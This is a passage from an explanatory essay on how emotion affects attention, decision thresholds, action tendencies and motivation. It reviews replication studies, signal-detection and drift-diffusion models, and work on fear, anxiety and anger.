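Jäger and Rüsseler (2016), in *Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire*, again found that pleasant emotion broadened attention. It didn't lengthen the list of actions people wanted to take, but it did lead them to list more social ones. In a separate experiment, training people to attend to large letters instead of small ones had no effect on what they wanted to do, so broader attention probably doesn't produce the longer lists.

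Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones thought the studies behind the rule about valence had confounded valence with motivational intensity, the strength of the urge to approach or avoid something. *The influence of affective states varying in motivational intensity on cognitive scope* explains that these studies had compared pleasant states that involve little urge to act, such as amusement and contentment, with unpleasant states that involve strong urges, such as fear and anger. The difference in attention could therefore come from motivational intensity. Narrow attention would help someone pursue a goal, and broad attention would help someone who has reached a goal, or given up on it, to find another.

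The two accounts disagree about pleasant states with a strong urge and unpleasant states with a weak one.

| State | If valence matters | If motivational intensity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Broad | Broad |
| Desire | Broad | Narrow |
| Sadness | Narrow | Broad |
| Disgust | Narrow | Narrow |

In 2008, Gable and Harmon-Jones showed 32 students pictures of desserts and rocks, each followed by a Navon letter. The dessert pictures narrowed attention. Two years later, in *The Blues Broaden, but the Nasty Narrows*, they reported that sad pictures broadened attention and disgusting ones narrowed it. These results matched the right-hand column, and the theory became influential.

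The finding that approach-motivated positive affect narrows attention has not replicated well. *Approach-motivated positive affect reduces breadth of attention*, an independent replication from 2016, was counted as a success, but it reproduced only half of the original pattern. Appetising pictures slowed responses to large letters but did not speed responses to small ones. *Strongly-motivated positive affects induce faster responses to local than global information* (Noguchi and Tomoike, 2016) did find faster responses to small letters, using displays designed to remove the usual advantage of large ones.

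Later tests have mostly found no such effects. *The effect of sadness on global-local processing* (von Mühlenen, Bellaera and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of the claim about sadness, run in Britain and India. *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation* (De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel, 2023) and *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)* (Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues, 2025) report online tests of the claim about desire.

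| Replication | What people saw | People analysed | Effect on breadth in response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Mühlenen and colleagues | Sad or neutral pictures | 76 | None |
| von Mühlenen and colleagues | Sad or neutral videos | 75 | None |
| De Luca and colleagues | Appetising or other pictures, in four experiments | 320 | None |
| Goodhew and colleagues | New pictures of desserts or rocks | 204 | None |

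These failures are unusually informative. In every experiment people found large letters faster than small ones, so the task was working. Goodhew and colleagues also calculated that the response times they observed were about 12 times more likely if desserts had no effect than if they had one. They had each person rate how pleasant every picture was and how strongly it made them want to approach or avoid it. Neither rating predicted breadth of attention, which counts against the predictions in both columns of the earlier table.

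The error rates provide some weak evidence for Gable and Harmon-Jones's prediction. In von Mühlenen and colleagues' study, people made relatively fewer mistakes with large letters after sad pictures and sad videos, but the effect was small and there were only eight trials per condition. De Luca and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in errors in one of their four experiments, but it disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the original, longer pauses between trials.

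Goodhew and colleagues suggest that the original result may have depended on the pictures used. A dessert is usually a single object in the middle of a photograph, while rocks tend to fill the frame. But De Luca and colleagues used the original pictures and still found no effect on response times. The online setting is not a full explanation either, since the work on sadness took place in laboratories. The original experiment had only 32 people, so luck may explain much of its very large effect.

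A better defence of the theory is that the desserts aroused only weak desire. On a scale from 0 to 4, people in the 2025 study rated their urge to approach or avoid the desserts at 2.27 on average, compared with 1.75 for the rocks. That half-point difference is too small for a strong test of what craving does, let alone terror. But *Not feeling it* had people relive emotional events from their own lives in one experiment and view emotional pictures in another, and found no robust effect on the breadth of attention. If anything, the unpleasant pictures broadened it slightly.

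*Does Emotion Directly Tune the Scope of Attention?* proposes that a good feeling encourages people to keep whatever focus they already have and a bad feeling encourages them to drop it, so neither has a fixed effect on the breadth of attention. This could explain why studies disagree, but it doesn't easily explain the recent null results. People in the dessert experiments already favoured the large letters, so the more pleasant pictures should have strengthened that preference, but they didn't.

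The evidence that emotional stimuli capture attention has held up much better than the evidence that emotion changes the breadth of attention. After a strongly emotional picture in a rapid stream of images, people briefly fail to see what comes next, which researchers call emotion-induced blindness. Goodhew and colleagues note that it occurs with very different kinds of pictures, so the emotion is probably responsible, rather than a visual quirk of one set. The emotional picture takes up attention needed to see the next image, but this can happen without narrowing the area a person attends to.

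### How arousal could strengthen some signals and weaken others

*Norepinephrine ignites local hotspots of neuronal excitation* (Mather, Clewett and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory of how an emotion could make attention more selective without narrowing it in space. The theory concerns noradrenaline, also called norepinephrine, a chemical that changes how readily neurons respond.

Before an arousing event, some of the things a person perceives or thinks about already have priority because they are relevant to a goal or stand out. The neurons that represent them are more active and release more glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. When something alarming or exciting happens, the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, releases noradrenaline across much of the brain.

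Noradrenaline is released nearly everywhere in the brain, but it amplifies strong signals and suppresses weak ones. High glutamate prompts the release of extra noradrenaline nearby, which raises glutamate further. This loop creates a "hotspot" of strong activity. Where glutamate is low, the loop does not start, and noradrenaline suppresses activity.

The theory's hotspots depend on small local differences in noradrenaline tuning neighbouring groups of neurons differently. This is the least secure part of the theory, and researchers have yet to establish it. Blocking noradrenaline receptors in the cortex does make neurons respond less to arousal and to sensory input, and there is indirect evidence that glutamate can trigger noradrenaline release in a particular region.

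The theory's prediction about memory is easier to test. Suppose a robber's gun produces a signal of 10 in a calm witness's brain and the robber's jacket produces a signal of 4. If arousal raised both signals by half, they would become 15 and 6, and an aroused witness should remember both objects better than a calm one would. If arousal instead raises the strong signal by half and cuts the weak one by half, they become 15 and 2. The gun's signal is then 7.5 times as strong as the jacket's, up from 2.5 times, and the aroused witness should remember the gun better and the jacket worse than a calm one would.

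Psychologists have often observed this trade-off between a central object and its surroundings. *Echoes of Emotions Past*, a 2019 review, concludes that arousal helps people accurately remember the sensory features that had priority, but not less salient details at the edge of the event. Weapon focus fits the same pattern, but it provides little evidence about noradrenaline's role, because people who stare at a gun will remember less about the gunman's jacket whatever their brain chemistry.

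An experiment by Michiko Sakaki and others avoids this problem. People saw a neutral item and then an arousing picture. According to the summary in *Investigating memory for faces based on emotional contextual information*, the picture impaired memory for the preceding item when that item had low priority, and improved it when people had prioritised the item. The item came before the picture, so the picture can't have drawn people's eyes away from it. A general improvement or impairment of memory can't explain effects in opposite directions either. I think this is better evidence for selective strengthening than anything in the research on weapons.

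The theory also implies that "central" details should mean those that already have priority. If a witness has decided to memorise the robber's face, arousal should help them remember it, even with a gun in view. In the dessert experiments, the target was equally likely to be a large or a small letter, so neither size had priority. If arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, it should not have favoured either size.

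The things that matter to the walker might be spread over the whole street, since the people and places that offer safety are unlikely to be in the bushes. Fear could make the walker quicker to see a lit doorway at the far edge of view and slower to notice a poster directly ahead. A test that measured only the breadth of attention would not detect either change.

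## How emotion changes the speed and threshold of decisions

After hearing the rustle, the walker still has to decide whether to run. Goldenberg and Gross write that in fear "decisions accelerate". They also make the narrower claim that fear speeds up decisions about threats, for which they cite a single review from 2000. A frightened person might decide sooner because they extract information from the sound faster, or because they act on less of it. Acting on less isn't necessarily a mistake, because how much evidence someone should want before running depends on how bad it would be to run from nothing or to stay when the threat is real.

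### How much evidence is enough

Suppose that running from a harmless noise does the walker 10 units of harm, and that staying put beside an attacker does 1,000 units more harm than running would. Let p be the chance, before any sound, that an attacker is in the bushes. A sound multiplies the odds of an attacker by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sound if an attacker is there divided by its probability if nobody is. A sound with a ratio of 3 triples the odds.

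Having heard the sound, the walker should run if

chance of an attacker × cost of a miss > chance of no attacker × cost of a false alarm

In other words, the odds of an attacker must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If p is 0.001, the threshold is 999 × 0.01, or 9.99, and the walker should run only from a sound that is at least about ten times as probable when an attacker is there as when nobody is. If news of several muggings raises p to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.49, and the walker should run even from a sound that is twice as probable when nobody is there as when an attacker is.

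The change in behaviour can be large. Suppose the loudness of rustles follows a bell curve, and attackers are on average two standard deviations louder than cats and wind. If the threshold drops from 9.99 to 0.49, the walker fails to run from 9% of attackers instead of 56%, but runs from 26% of harmless rustles instead of under 2%.

This calculation doesn't require emotion. Someone who read the news and stayed calm should lower their threshold just as far. Fear may be how people usually make the adjustment, but to show that fear itself has an effect, an experimenter would have to frighten people, perhaps with an unrelated film, without changing the danger or the consequences of running or staying, and find that they still ran from weaker sounds.

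### False alarms and smoke detectors

Even with a well-set threshold, the walker will often run from a cat or the wind. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast, because one that never did might also miss a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection has set the body's less demanding defences, including panic, vomiting and cough, in the same way.

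The main example in Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) is an impala that hears a noise too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. Nesse calculates that if an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing, 999 out of 1,000 flights at the threshold will be false alarms.

That figure holds only for noises that are just loud enough to be worth fleeing from. The impala also flees from unmistakable lions, and those flights are not false alarms. In Nesse's calculations with the same ratio of losses from missed dangers to losses from false alarms, false alarms made up 50% of all responses when half of the cues came from real danger, and 89% when a tenth of them did. Nesse's later summary, *The smoke detector principle* (2018), drops this distinction and says of a similar case that 99% of responses will be false alarms. The principle still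 holds after this correction, but it is an argument about how a good defence would be designed. Nesse could find no measurements, for any biological defence, of how far the signs of danger and of safety overlap.

Nesse also expects thresholds to change with experience, rising after repeated harmless encounters and falling after each attack or narrow escape. Fear itself could also lower the threshold, an effect the basic formula does not include. People who have had a panic attack tend to react as though they had met a real danger, becoming more cautious and more prone to further attacks. If fear counts as evidence of danger, each false alarm makes the next more likely, and Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be a loop of this kind.

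The formula treats each decision as though it were the only one, so it can give the wrong answer. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that has to build up its food reserves before it can breed. It gains a unit of reserves when it forages and loses one when it flees. As the chance of a predator at each step rose from 5% to 20%, the best strategy was to flee less readily, because fleeing only postponed the risk and left the animal hungrier. When the researchers added an unavoidable risk of death from other causes, the best strategy was to flee more readily as predators went from very rare to fairly common, then less readily when they were very common.

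The ordinary advice applies again if the danger will soon pass, because waiting then makes a person safer. Fear that lasts only a short time suits this kind of danger. Someone who has to cross a dangerous district every night has reason to run from fewer noises than a visitor does.

### Adding time to the decision

The walker can keep listening to the rustle, which we have so far treated as a single piece of evidence that arrives all at once. Listening longer usually improves the walker's judgement, but it takes time. Psychologists describe this trade-off with the drift-diffusion model. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains the model for researchers without much mathematics.

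In the model, the state of the evidence is a point that moves between two boundaries, which for the walker would be "threat" at the top and "safe" at the bottom. Noise jolts the point up and down, but on average it drifts towards the correct boundary at a rate v. The person decides when the point reaches either boundary. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. Response time also includes the time needed to take in the stimulus and move the muscles, typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

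For a point that starts halfway between the boundaries, with one unit of noise,

chance of being correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If v is 1 and a is 2, decisions take about 0.76 seconds and 88% are correct. If a is 1, they take about 0.23 seconds and 73% are correct. Halving the distance makes decisions more than three times as fast and more than doubles the mistakes.

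Fear could speed up decisions by moving the boundaries, changing the rate or shifting the starting point. The table gives an invented worked example of each.

| What fear changes | When there is a threat | When there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (v = 1, a = 2) | 88% correct in 0.76 s | 88% correct in 0.76 s |
| The boundaries are half as far apart | 73% correct in 0.23 s | 73% correct in 0.23 s |
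| Evidence of a threat accumulates twice as fast | 98% correct in 0.48 s | 88% correct in 0.76 s |
| The point starts halfway from the middle to "threat" | 97% correct in 0.44 s | 64% correct in 0.79 s |

In all three cases, an experimenter who timed only responses to threats would conclude that fear speeds up decisions. The experimenter could use accuracy to distinguish closer boundaries from the other two changes, but would need harmless stimuli to distinguish a faster rate from a shifted starting point, because the shifted point produces many more false alarms. Those false alarms are also quick, averaging 0.42 seconds in this example, while correct "safe" answers take 0.99. With a central starting point, right and wrong answers take equally long. Researchers find the settings that best reproduce both a person's mistakes and the whole spread of their response times.

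The formula's p affects the starting point, because someone who already expects an attacker needs less further evidence to reach "threat". News of muggings should therefore shift the starting point whether or not the news is frightening.

The diffusion model suits quick choices between two options. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists among the model's central assumptions that its settings stay constant over time. Fear that builds while the walker listens would break that assumption. The walker also has more than two options, because they can shout, hide or cross the road.

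### What anxiety does to the rate

In 2010, Corey White and colleagues used the model to study how anxious people process threats. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* describes an experiment in which people classified hundreds of letter strings as words or non-words. Some of the words were threatening. People prone to anxiety tended to be faster and more accurate with the threatening words than with the neutral ones, but neither trend was statistically significant. But when the researchers fitted the model, the drift rate for threatening words was significantly higher in the anxious people.

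Earlier experiments had found that worriers recognised threatening words faster only when a word and a non-word appeared together, according to *A cognitive model of pathological worry*. Many psychologists took this to mean that threats have an advantage only when they compete with something else. White's result suggests that the advantage exists without competition, but that response times alone are not sensitive enough to detect it. *Using diffusion models to understand clinical disorders*, a companion paper by White, Ratcliff and colleagues, uses simulations to make the general case for the method. A single change in the rate at which evidence accumulates can produce small gains in both speed and accuracy, each easy to miss.

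But a higher rate means that anxious people gathered evidence faster as they read, not that they needed less of it to decide. They may have been more familiar with words they often worry about. The experiment also compared people with different personalities and did not require anyone to feel afraid. *Computational modelling of attentional bias towards threat in paediatric anxiety* comes closer to emotion by measuring how anxious the children felt at the time. The more anxious children had a higher drift rate on trials with fearful faces, but they were more accurate only when the task was demanding.

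The evidence for a shift in the starting point is weaker. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, people judged whether actions were aggressive. They started closer to "aggressive" when the face was neutral than when it was fearful, and more so when they were under threat themselves. The researchers had not expected this, and warn that starting points are hard to estimate in their task. Being under threat did not change response times.

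### Choosing when to flee

Word tasks are very different from escaping an attacker. In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 28 people while they played a game in which they chose when to flee a virtual predator. The predator moved slowly towards the player's triangle and at some point sped up to attack. Players earned more the longer they waited, but if they waited too long, the predator caught them, and they lost that round's money and received an electric shock. Players could tell from the predator's colour roughly how far away it would be when it attacked.

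The researchers call predators that attacked from far away "fast" and those that crept close first "slow", although all moved at the same speeds. The threat of a bigger shock made players flee earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. Just before players fled from fast predators, the midcingulate cortex and the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the midbrain, were more active. Before they fled from slow ones, the more active regions included the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal cortex, which contribute to memory and planning. The paper calls these the "reactive" and "cognitive" fear circuits.

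Players fled sooner from fast predators because the game required it, and a perfectly calm player would have done the same, so their earlier escapes don't show that fear speeds up choice. The researchers had made escape impossible once an attack began so that quick reactions would make no difference. The results suggest that people weigh the stakes more when they have time, but this is uncertain because fast predators left players a narrower range of moments to choose from, and so less room for the shock to affect their choice.

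In *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety*, Fung, Qi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same data using a measure of each player's trait anxiety. More anxious players fled earlier from the slow predators but not from the fast ones, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in range. They also escaped the slow predators more often and earned less money across the game. Whether they chose badly depends on how much they minded the shocks, because under the threshold formula someone who finds a shock twice as unpleasant should flee on weaker evidence.

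People can escape quickly and still respond to the details of a threat. Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, confronted 59 people with 13 natural threats in virtual reality. Whether and when people fled depended on what the threat was, where it seemed to be heading and how soon it would reach them, and their choices showed signs of planning. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* suggests that even very fast escapes can take account of obstacles and trade-offs because the brain has worked out what to do beforehand. For example, a walker who noticed a lit doorway a minute ago can head for it at once, partly because the thinking was done before the fear began.

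### Stopping to find out more

A frightened walker may also freeze for a moment. Animals commonly freeze when a predator is at an intermediate distance, and fight or flee when it is about to strike. *Freeze for action* (2017) describes freezing as attentive immobility, which makes an animal harder to detect and improves its perception. Freezing differs from tonic immobility, a temporary paralysis that *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence* calls a last resort when a threat is unavoidable.

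A frozen animal can still be ready to act. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* compares freezing to a brake, with the muscles tense and the heart slowed while several actions are still possible. In the diffusion model, the animal keeps its decision boundaries apart and continues collecting evidence, but prepares its muscles so that it can move quickly once it decides.

Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on how close the danger is. In the worked example, raising accuracy from 73% to 88% took about half a second, in which an attacker running at 6 metres a second covers about 3 metres. The walker can safely wait that long if the attacker is 30 metres away, but not if the attacker is 4 metres away. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) accordingly includes in its account of defence a stage of threat assessment, in which the animal watches the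 threat, predicts what it will do and looks for safety.

There is some evidence that people perceive differently while frozen. *Incident experience predicts freezing-like responses in firefighters* cites a study in which a slowing heart rate was associated with better detection of coarse visual information relative to fine detail. That might help someone notice a large shape in the bushes but not identify it.

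Better perception should lead to better decisions, but results on freezing under threat conflict. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* (2026) discusses a proposal by Karin Roelofs and Peter Dayan that freezing helps the action that follows. An earlier experiment found that people responded both faster and more accurately under threat. In the 2026 study, people stood more still as the threat approached and then responded faster, but they made more mistakes. This looks less like better perception than like a lower decision threshold, where people act on less evidence. A fairer test of the proposal would vary how much people could learn while frozen. If freezing helps people gather information, it should improve accuracy most when there is something useful to see.

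### When threat makes decisions slower

Threat can speed up responses that have nothing to do with it. In *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion*, people under threat were quicker to indicate where they had seen a picture, whether it showed a happy face, a fearful face or an object. They may have needed less evidence before deciding, or simply moved faster, and neither explanation requires them to process threatening pictures differently.

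Emotion can also slow decisions down. Forster, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues (2014), in *Moderate threat causes longer lasting disruption to processing in anxious individuals*, briefly showed people a face and then asked them to identify a string of letters. When the face showed a mixture of surprise and fear, people prone to anxiety were slower to identify letters that appeared about three seconds later. They may still have been trying to work out what the face meant. *Observer's anxiety facilitates magnocellular processing of clear facial threat cues* similarly reports that anxious people did better with clear signs of threat and worse with ambiguous ones. A frightened face looking to one side counts as clear because it shows where the danger is, while one looking straight at the viewer does not.

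*The impact of anxiety upon cognition* reviews a common explanation, that threats compete with the task for limited mental resources. On this account, fear should most impair tasks that involve conflict or need sustained attention. It should have little effect on habitual responses, and may even improve them. Someone afraid of something in the bushes might jump aside faster than usual but take longer to work out the quickest way home.

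The claim that fear speeds up decisions is therefore most plausible when the threat is clear and close and the person has a simple response ready. People may hesitate, freeze or dwell on a threat that is ambiguous or distant, so the claim is least plausible in those cases. These experiments concern only fear and anxiety, so they can't support a claim about emotions in general. Sadness and contentment involve no obvious need to hurry, and anger would need separate tests that distinguish a quicker choice from a more forceful action.

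Even for fear, it remains hard to tell whether people answer sooner because of the emotion or because they have chosen to hurry. Myers and colleagues note that people can move their decision boundaries at least partly at will, and do so when an experimenter tells them to be fast or to be accurate. People under threat may deliberately do the same. Paying them well for accuracy and nothing for speed would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they still answered too soon when a shock was possible, and the shock did not depend on their answers, fear would be a better explanation than strategy.

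## How emotion changes motivation and action

A walker's belief that someone is hiding in the bushes doesn't by itself determine what the walker does next, since a police officer with the same belief might walk towards the bushes. Motivational theorists think that fear adds a readiness to get away. In their view, safety takes precedence over the walker's other goals, and the walker will put more effort into reaching it and need less prompting to start moving.

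### Frijda's action tendencies

Nico Frijda developed the most influential version of this idea, which the philosopher Andrea Scarantino sets out in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*. Frijda defined an action tendency by its goal rather than by particular movements. Anger is a tendency to attack, so people can express it by shouting, spreading slander or reporting someone to the police. Unlike a reflex, an action tendency leaves people free to hold back or wait for a better moment.

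Many action tendencies have nothing to do with emotion, such as Scarantino's tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. Frijda thought a tendency becomes emotional when it gains "control precedence", which Scarantino says has four features. The tendency interrupts other activities, keeps the person looking for chances to act on it, prepares mind and body while shutting out other goals, and makes the action hard to interrupt once begun. A frightened walker, for example, stops rehearsing a speech, looks for a way out, tenses up, and may run straight past a friend who calls out.

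In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls suggests that such flexible states might have evolved because they let genes specify goals, such as avoiding pain, rather than particular movements. The animal is then free to use any action that achieves the goal. Someone afraid of a dark path, for example, can run, phone a friend or take another route home.

Some emotions fit the scheme less easily because they don't seem to aim at anything. Frijda described joy as a general readiness to engage with the world and sadness as the absence of that readiness. He also included mental actions, such as going over a regretted choice. This makes the theory more complete but harder to test, since almost any behaviour could express some tendency, so researchers would need to say beforehand which actions count. In later work with Gerrod Parrott, Frijda accepted that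 one tendency can belong to several emotions. Submission, for instance, can be part of shame, awe or admiration, so the tendency alone doesn't identify the emotion.

Some fearful behaviour may not need a separate motivational state. Blakemore (2017), in *Emotion in Action*, points out that the amygdala can trigger freezing and a stronger startle through direct connections to areas that control movement. Eder (2017), in *From boxology to theory*, objects more broadly that accounts like Frijda's typically lack a mechanistic model of how motivation produces action.

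### How fast to act

Yael Niv and colleagues offered such a model in 2007 for one aspect of motivation, vigour, which is how quickly and energetically an animal acts. Acting fast takes effort, while acting slowly wastes time. Suppose that performing an action with latency t costs C/t in effort, and that each second of delay costs R. Then

total cost = C/t + Rt

The total is lowest when C/t² equals R, which gives

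best latency = √(C/R)

If C is 1 and R is 0.25, the best latency is 2 seconds and the total cost is 1. If R rises to 1, the best latency falls to 1 second and the total cost rises to 2. Someone who still took 2 seconds would have a total cost of 2.5. Because of the square root, the cost of each second of delay has to quadruple for the best latency to halve.

In Niv and colleagues' account, R is the average rate of reward, which determines how much reward an animal misses by delaying. They proposed that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals this rate. Since a delay forfeits the same amount of reward whatever the animal is doing, a higher R should speed up all its actions, including those unrelated to the reward. This could explain why people in energised states also talk and walk faster, and why sad people move slowly even though their muscles work normally.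 If little seems worth hurrying for and R falls to 0.04, the best latency is 5 seconds.

For fear, we can treat R as the harm that the walker risks with each second of delay. Fear might also prepare the body and so reduce C. If C starts at 1 and R at 0.25, cutting C to 0.25 shortens the best latency to 1 second, and so does raising R to 1. But the effort cost, C/t, falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first case and rises to 1 in the second. An experimenter who measured exertion as well as speed could therefore tell whether frightened people had become more willing to make an effort or found it easier to move.

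The formula doesn't explain which action someone chooses, or where they set their decision boundaries. It also assumes that acting sooner is better, which is wrong for an animal that stays safe by keeping still. Like the threshold rule for running away, it applies to calm people too, so it is compatible with Moors's goal-directed theory. If an emotion about one thing changed how hard people worked at something unrelated, that would be better evidence that emotion itself matters.

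### Anger and effort

Heather Lench, who also led the disputed meta-analysis of 687 studies, has looked for such an effect with anger in the seven studies reported in *Anger has benefits for attaining goals* (Lench, Reed and colleagues, 2023). In the first, students looked at pictures chosen to induce anger, another emotion or no particular emotion, supposedly for a memory exercise, and then solved anagrams. The angry students did nearly 40% better than the neutral group on the difficult anagrams (Fortune, 2023), but anger made no difference on the easy ones. The angry students also spent more time on the anagrams than students in the other emotional conditions (PsyPost, *New psychology research reveals how a negative emotion can help you succeed*), so they seem to have persisted longer rather than just worked faster.

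In other studies, angry people scored higher in a video game with obstacles to avoid, but not in games without them. They also did more to prevent a financial loss than people who were physiologically aroused but not angry, so arousal alone doesn't explain that result. In another study, anger led people to cheat more and take more prizes they hadn't earned, so it can evidently help people get what they want by dishonest means as well as honest ones.

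Two of the studies warrant more caution. The journal published a correction that revised every paragraph of the results for the study in which anger shortened reaction times. The other study found that anger predicted voting in the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, but it measured expected anger. Before each election, the researchers asked people how angry they would be if their candidate lost, according to Progressive Charlestown's *Anger can be useful when facing a challenge, study says* (2023). People who expected to be angry may also simply have cared more about the election. Anger is also not the only emotion that can help, since amusement and desire sometimes did too, according to ScienceBlog's *Want to achieve your goals?*.

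The anagram result is hard to explain on a narrow reading of Frijda, because a tendency to attack whatever was in the pictures would not help anyone solve a word puzzle. The result fits better with the idea that anger puts people in a general state of approach, pushing towards goals and trying to overcome obstacles. Carver and Harmon-Jones (2009), in *Anger and Approach*, defended this idea against other psychologists. On their view, anger is unpleasant but belongs to the same broad motivational system as the pursuit of rewards, whereas fear belongs to the system for avoiding harm. They also interpreted differences in electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain as reflecting whether people are motivated to approach or withdraw, rather than whether they feel good or bad.

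Questionnaires provide some support. PANAS, a common measure of mood, has a scale for "positive activation", with items such as "determined" and "alert". *PANAS positive activation is associated with anger* (2009) found in four studies that situations that provoked anger raised scores on this scale, and that angrier people scored higher. The scale measures energy and engagement as well as pleasure, so these results don't mean that the anger was pleasant.

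However, angry people don't always approach. The appraisal theorist Ira Roseman thinks that people can learn to sulk or withdraw when the person who angers them is more powerful. We would expect this if people's judgement that they have the power to deal with a situation helps turn their anger into action.

### When emotion changes the estimate of risk

Emotions can also change action by changing beliefs. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fear made people's estimates of risk more pessimistic and anger made them more optimistic, whether the emotion arose naturally or the experimenters induced it. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, even though anger and fear are both unpleasant.

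Emotion can change how likely people think a bad outcome is, which makes it harder to show that it changes motivation. Suppose someone is deciding whether to confront a manager. They value speaking up at 8 units and see a 20% chance that it will cause 50 units of trouble. The expected trouble is 10 units, so they keep quiet. If anger lowers their estimate of the chance to 10%, the expected trouble falls to 5 units and they speak. But they would also speak if anger left the estimate at 20% and raised the value of speaking up from 8 to 12 units.

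An angry person might confront someone because they think the odds are better, or because they care more about the goal or less about the possible harm. An observer would see the same confrontation either way. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell everyone the true odds and check that they believed them. If angry people still took the risk more often, a changed estimate of the odds could not be the reason.

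### Learning from emotion

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* that emotion affects behaviour mostly by helping people learn and by giving them feelings to pursue or avoid. They reject the view that emotion's main function is to cause behaviour directly.

One theory distinguishes conscious emotion from automatic affect, a quick twinge of liking or disliking that can arise in perhaps a tenth of a second. According to the theory, conscious fear takes seconds, and more likely minutes, because the person has to appraise the danger, become aroused and recognise the arousal as fear. Someone who meets a tiger should start running before then. Conscious fear may help them keep running, but its main use is to make them avoid the meadow where they met the tiger in future.

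Baumeister and colleagues use guilt as their main illustration. A person hurts a friend, feels guilty and thinks about what they should have done. They come away with a new rule for similar situations and a trace of bad feeling attached to the old behaviour. The next time they are tempted to repeat it, a twinge of guilt steers them away. The researchers write that "the purpose of emotions is to control you", and argue that this also explains why people can't turn off emotions at will. If people could, they would have no need to change the behaviour that made them feel guilty.

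People often feel emotions without acting on them. Cinema audiences can be frightened, angry and sad within two hours without leaving their seats, and frightened soldiers sometimes walk towards the enemy. In a 1984 mood-freezing experiment, Gloria Manucia and colleagues gave some participants a placebo and told them that it would stop their mood from changing for about an hour. Sad people normally helped more than people in a neutral mood, but sad people who thought their mood was fixed helped less than anyone else. This suggests that the other sad people had been helping in order to feel better.

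Later experiments found the same pattern for other behaviour. Sad people no longer ate extra cookies when researchers told them eating wouldn't change their mood. Upset people procrastinated only when they thought it might cheer them up and the distractions were enjoyable. In a study of people who had been insulted, a mood-freezing pill eliminated the increase in aggression.

Nathan DeWall, who co-authored the theory, later led a meta-analysis of the two views, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (DeWall et al., 2016). Only 22% of tests of whether current emotion guides behaviour and judgement were statistically significant, compared with 87% for anticipated emotion, although researchers had rarely tested the latter.

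The percentage of significant results is a poor measure of an effect. If current emotion had no effect and researchers reported every test, only about 5% of results would be significant. Small studies also often miss real effects. An experiment with 30 people in each of two groups would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about a fifth of the time, so a modest effect could easily produce a figure like 22%.

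The 87% may be too high, because journals tend to publish successful tests. *Credibility of results in emotion science* (2024) found signs of such selection in two leading emotion journals, and predicted that between 15% and 70% of replications would succeed. That analysis didn't examine studies of anticipated emotion separately, but it is a reason not to rely on a small set of mostly positive results.

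### The motivational reply

In *Do Emotions Cause Actions, and If So How?*, Scarantino (2017) argues that emotions cause actions. One objection to the argument that emotions start too late to cause actions is that it depends on defining an emotion as a conscious feeling. If fear includes appraising the danger and getting ready to escape, it starts before the person runs.

Scarantino also argues that a twinge of dislike is too crude to explain what people do. A tiger and an insult are both bad, but people tend to run from the tiger and confront the person who insulted them. The evidence that anger involves approach strengthens this objection. Baumeister and colleagues accept that automatic affect can carry more information than "good" or "bad". But if it carries enough to prepare someone to flee from a tiger and confront a rival, it does what motivational theorists think emotion does, and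 much of the disagreement is then about which part of the process to call emotion.

Scarantino answers the examples of cinema audiences and soldiers by arguing that a cause need only make its effect more likely. Smoking causes cancer even though many smokers never get it. Suppose 5% of calm people would leave a party early, compared with 30% of frightened people. Fear would then cause about five in six of the frightened people's early departures, even though most frightened people would stay.

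Scarantino accepts that the mood-freezing experiments may show that people regulate their emotional impulses according to what they expect to feel. But this doesn't make the original emotion any less of a cause, just as hunger still causes eating even though people eat to relieve it.

This reply answers the claim that emotion has no causal role, but the experiments still create a problem for Frijda's theory. Frijda held that anger brings a tendency to attack, so it is surprising that a belief about mood could eliminate the extra aggression. Perhaps the insulted people still had the urge to attack but saw no point in acting on it. Or the pill may have affected them in another way, such as by making them pay more attention to their feelings. Measuring the urge to retaliate, as well as the retaliation, would help to show whether the urge had disappeared or people had held it back.

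Guilt would be an especially good test because it concerns harm to a particular person. Someone who has broken a friend's camera might offer to replace it to put things right or to stop feeling guilty. Either way, they might also learn to be more careful, as the feedback theory predicts. If they only want relief, a reliable way to cheer themselves up should work as well as replacing the camera, and they should lose interest in replacing it if they believe nothing can change their mood. If guilt is a readiness to make amends, they should still want their friend to have a working camera.

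## How the body and brain-wide networks change state

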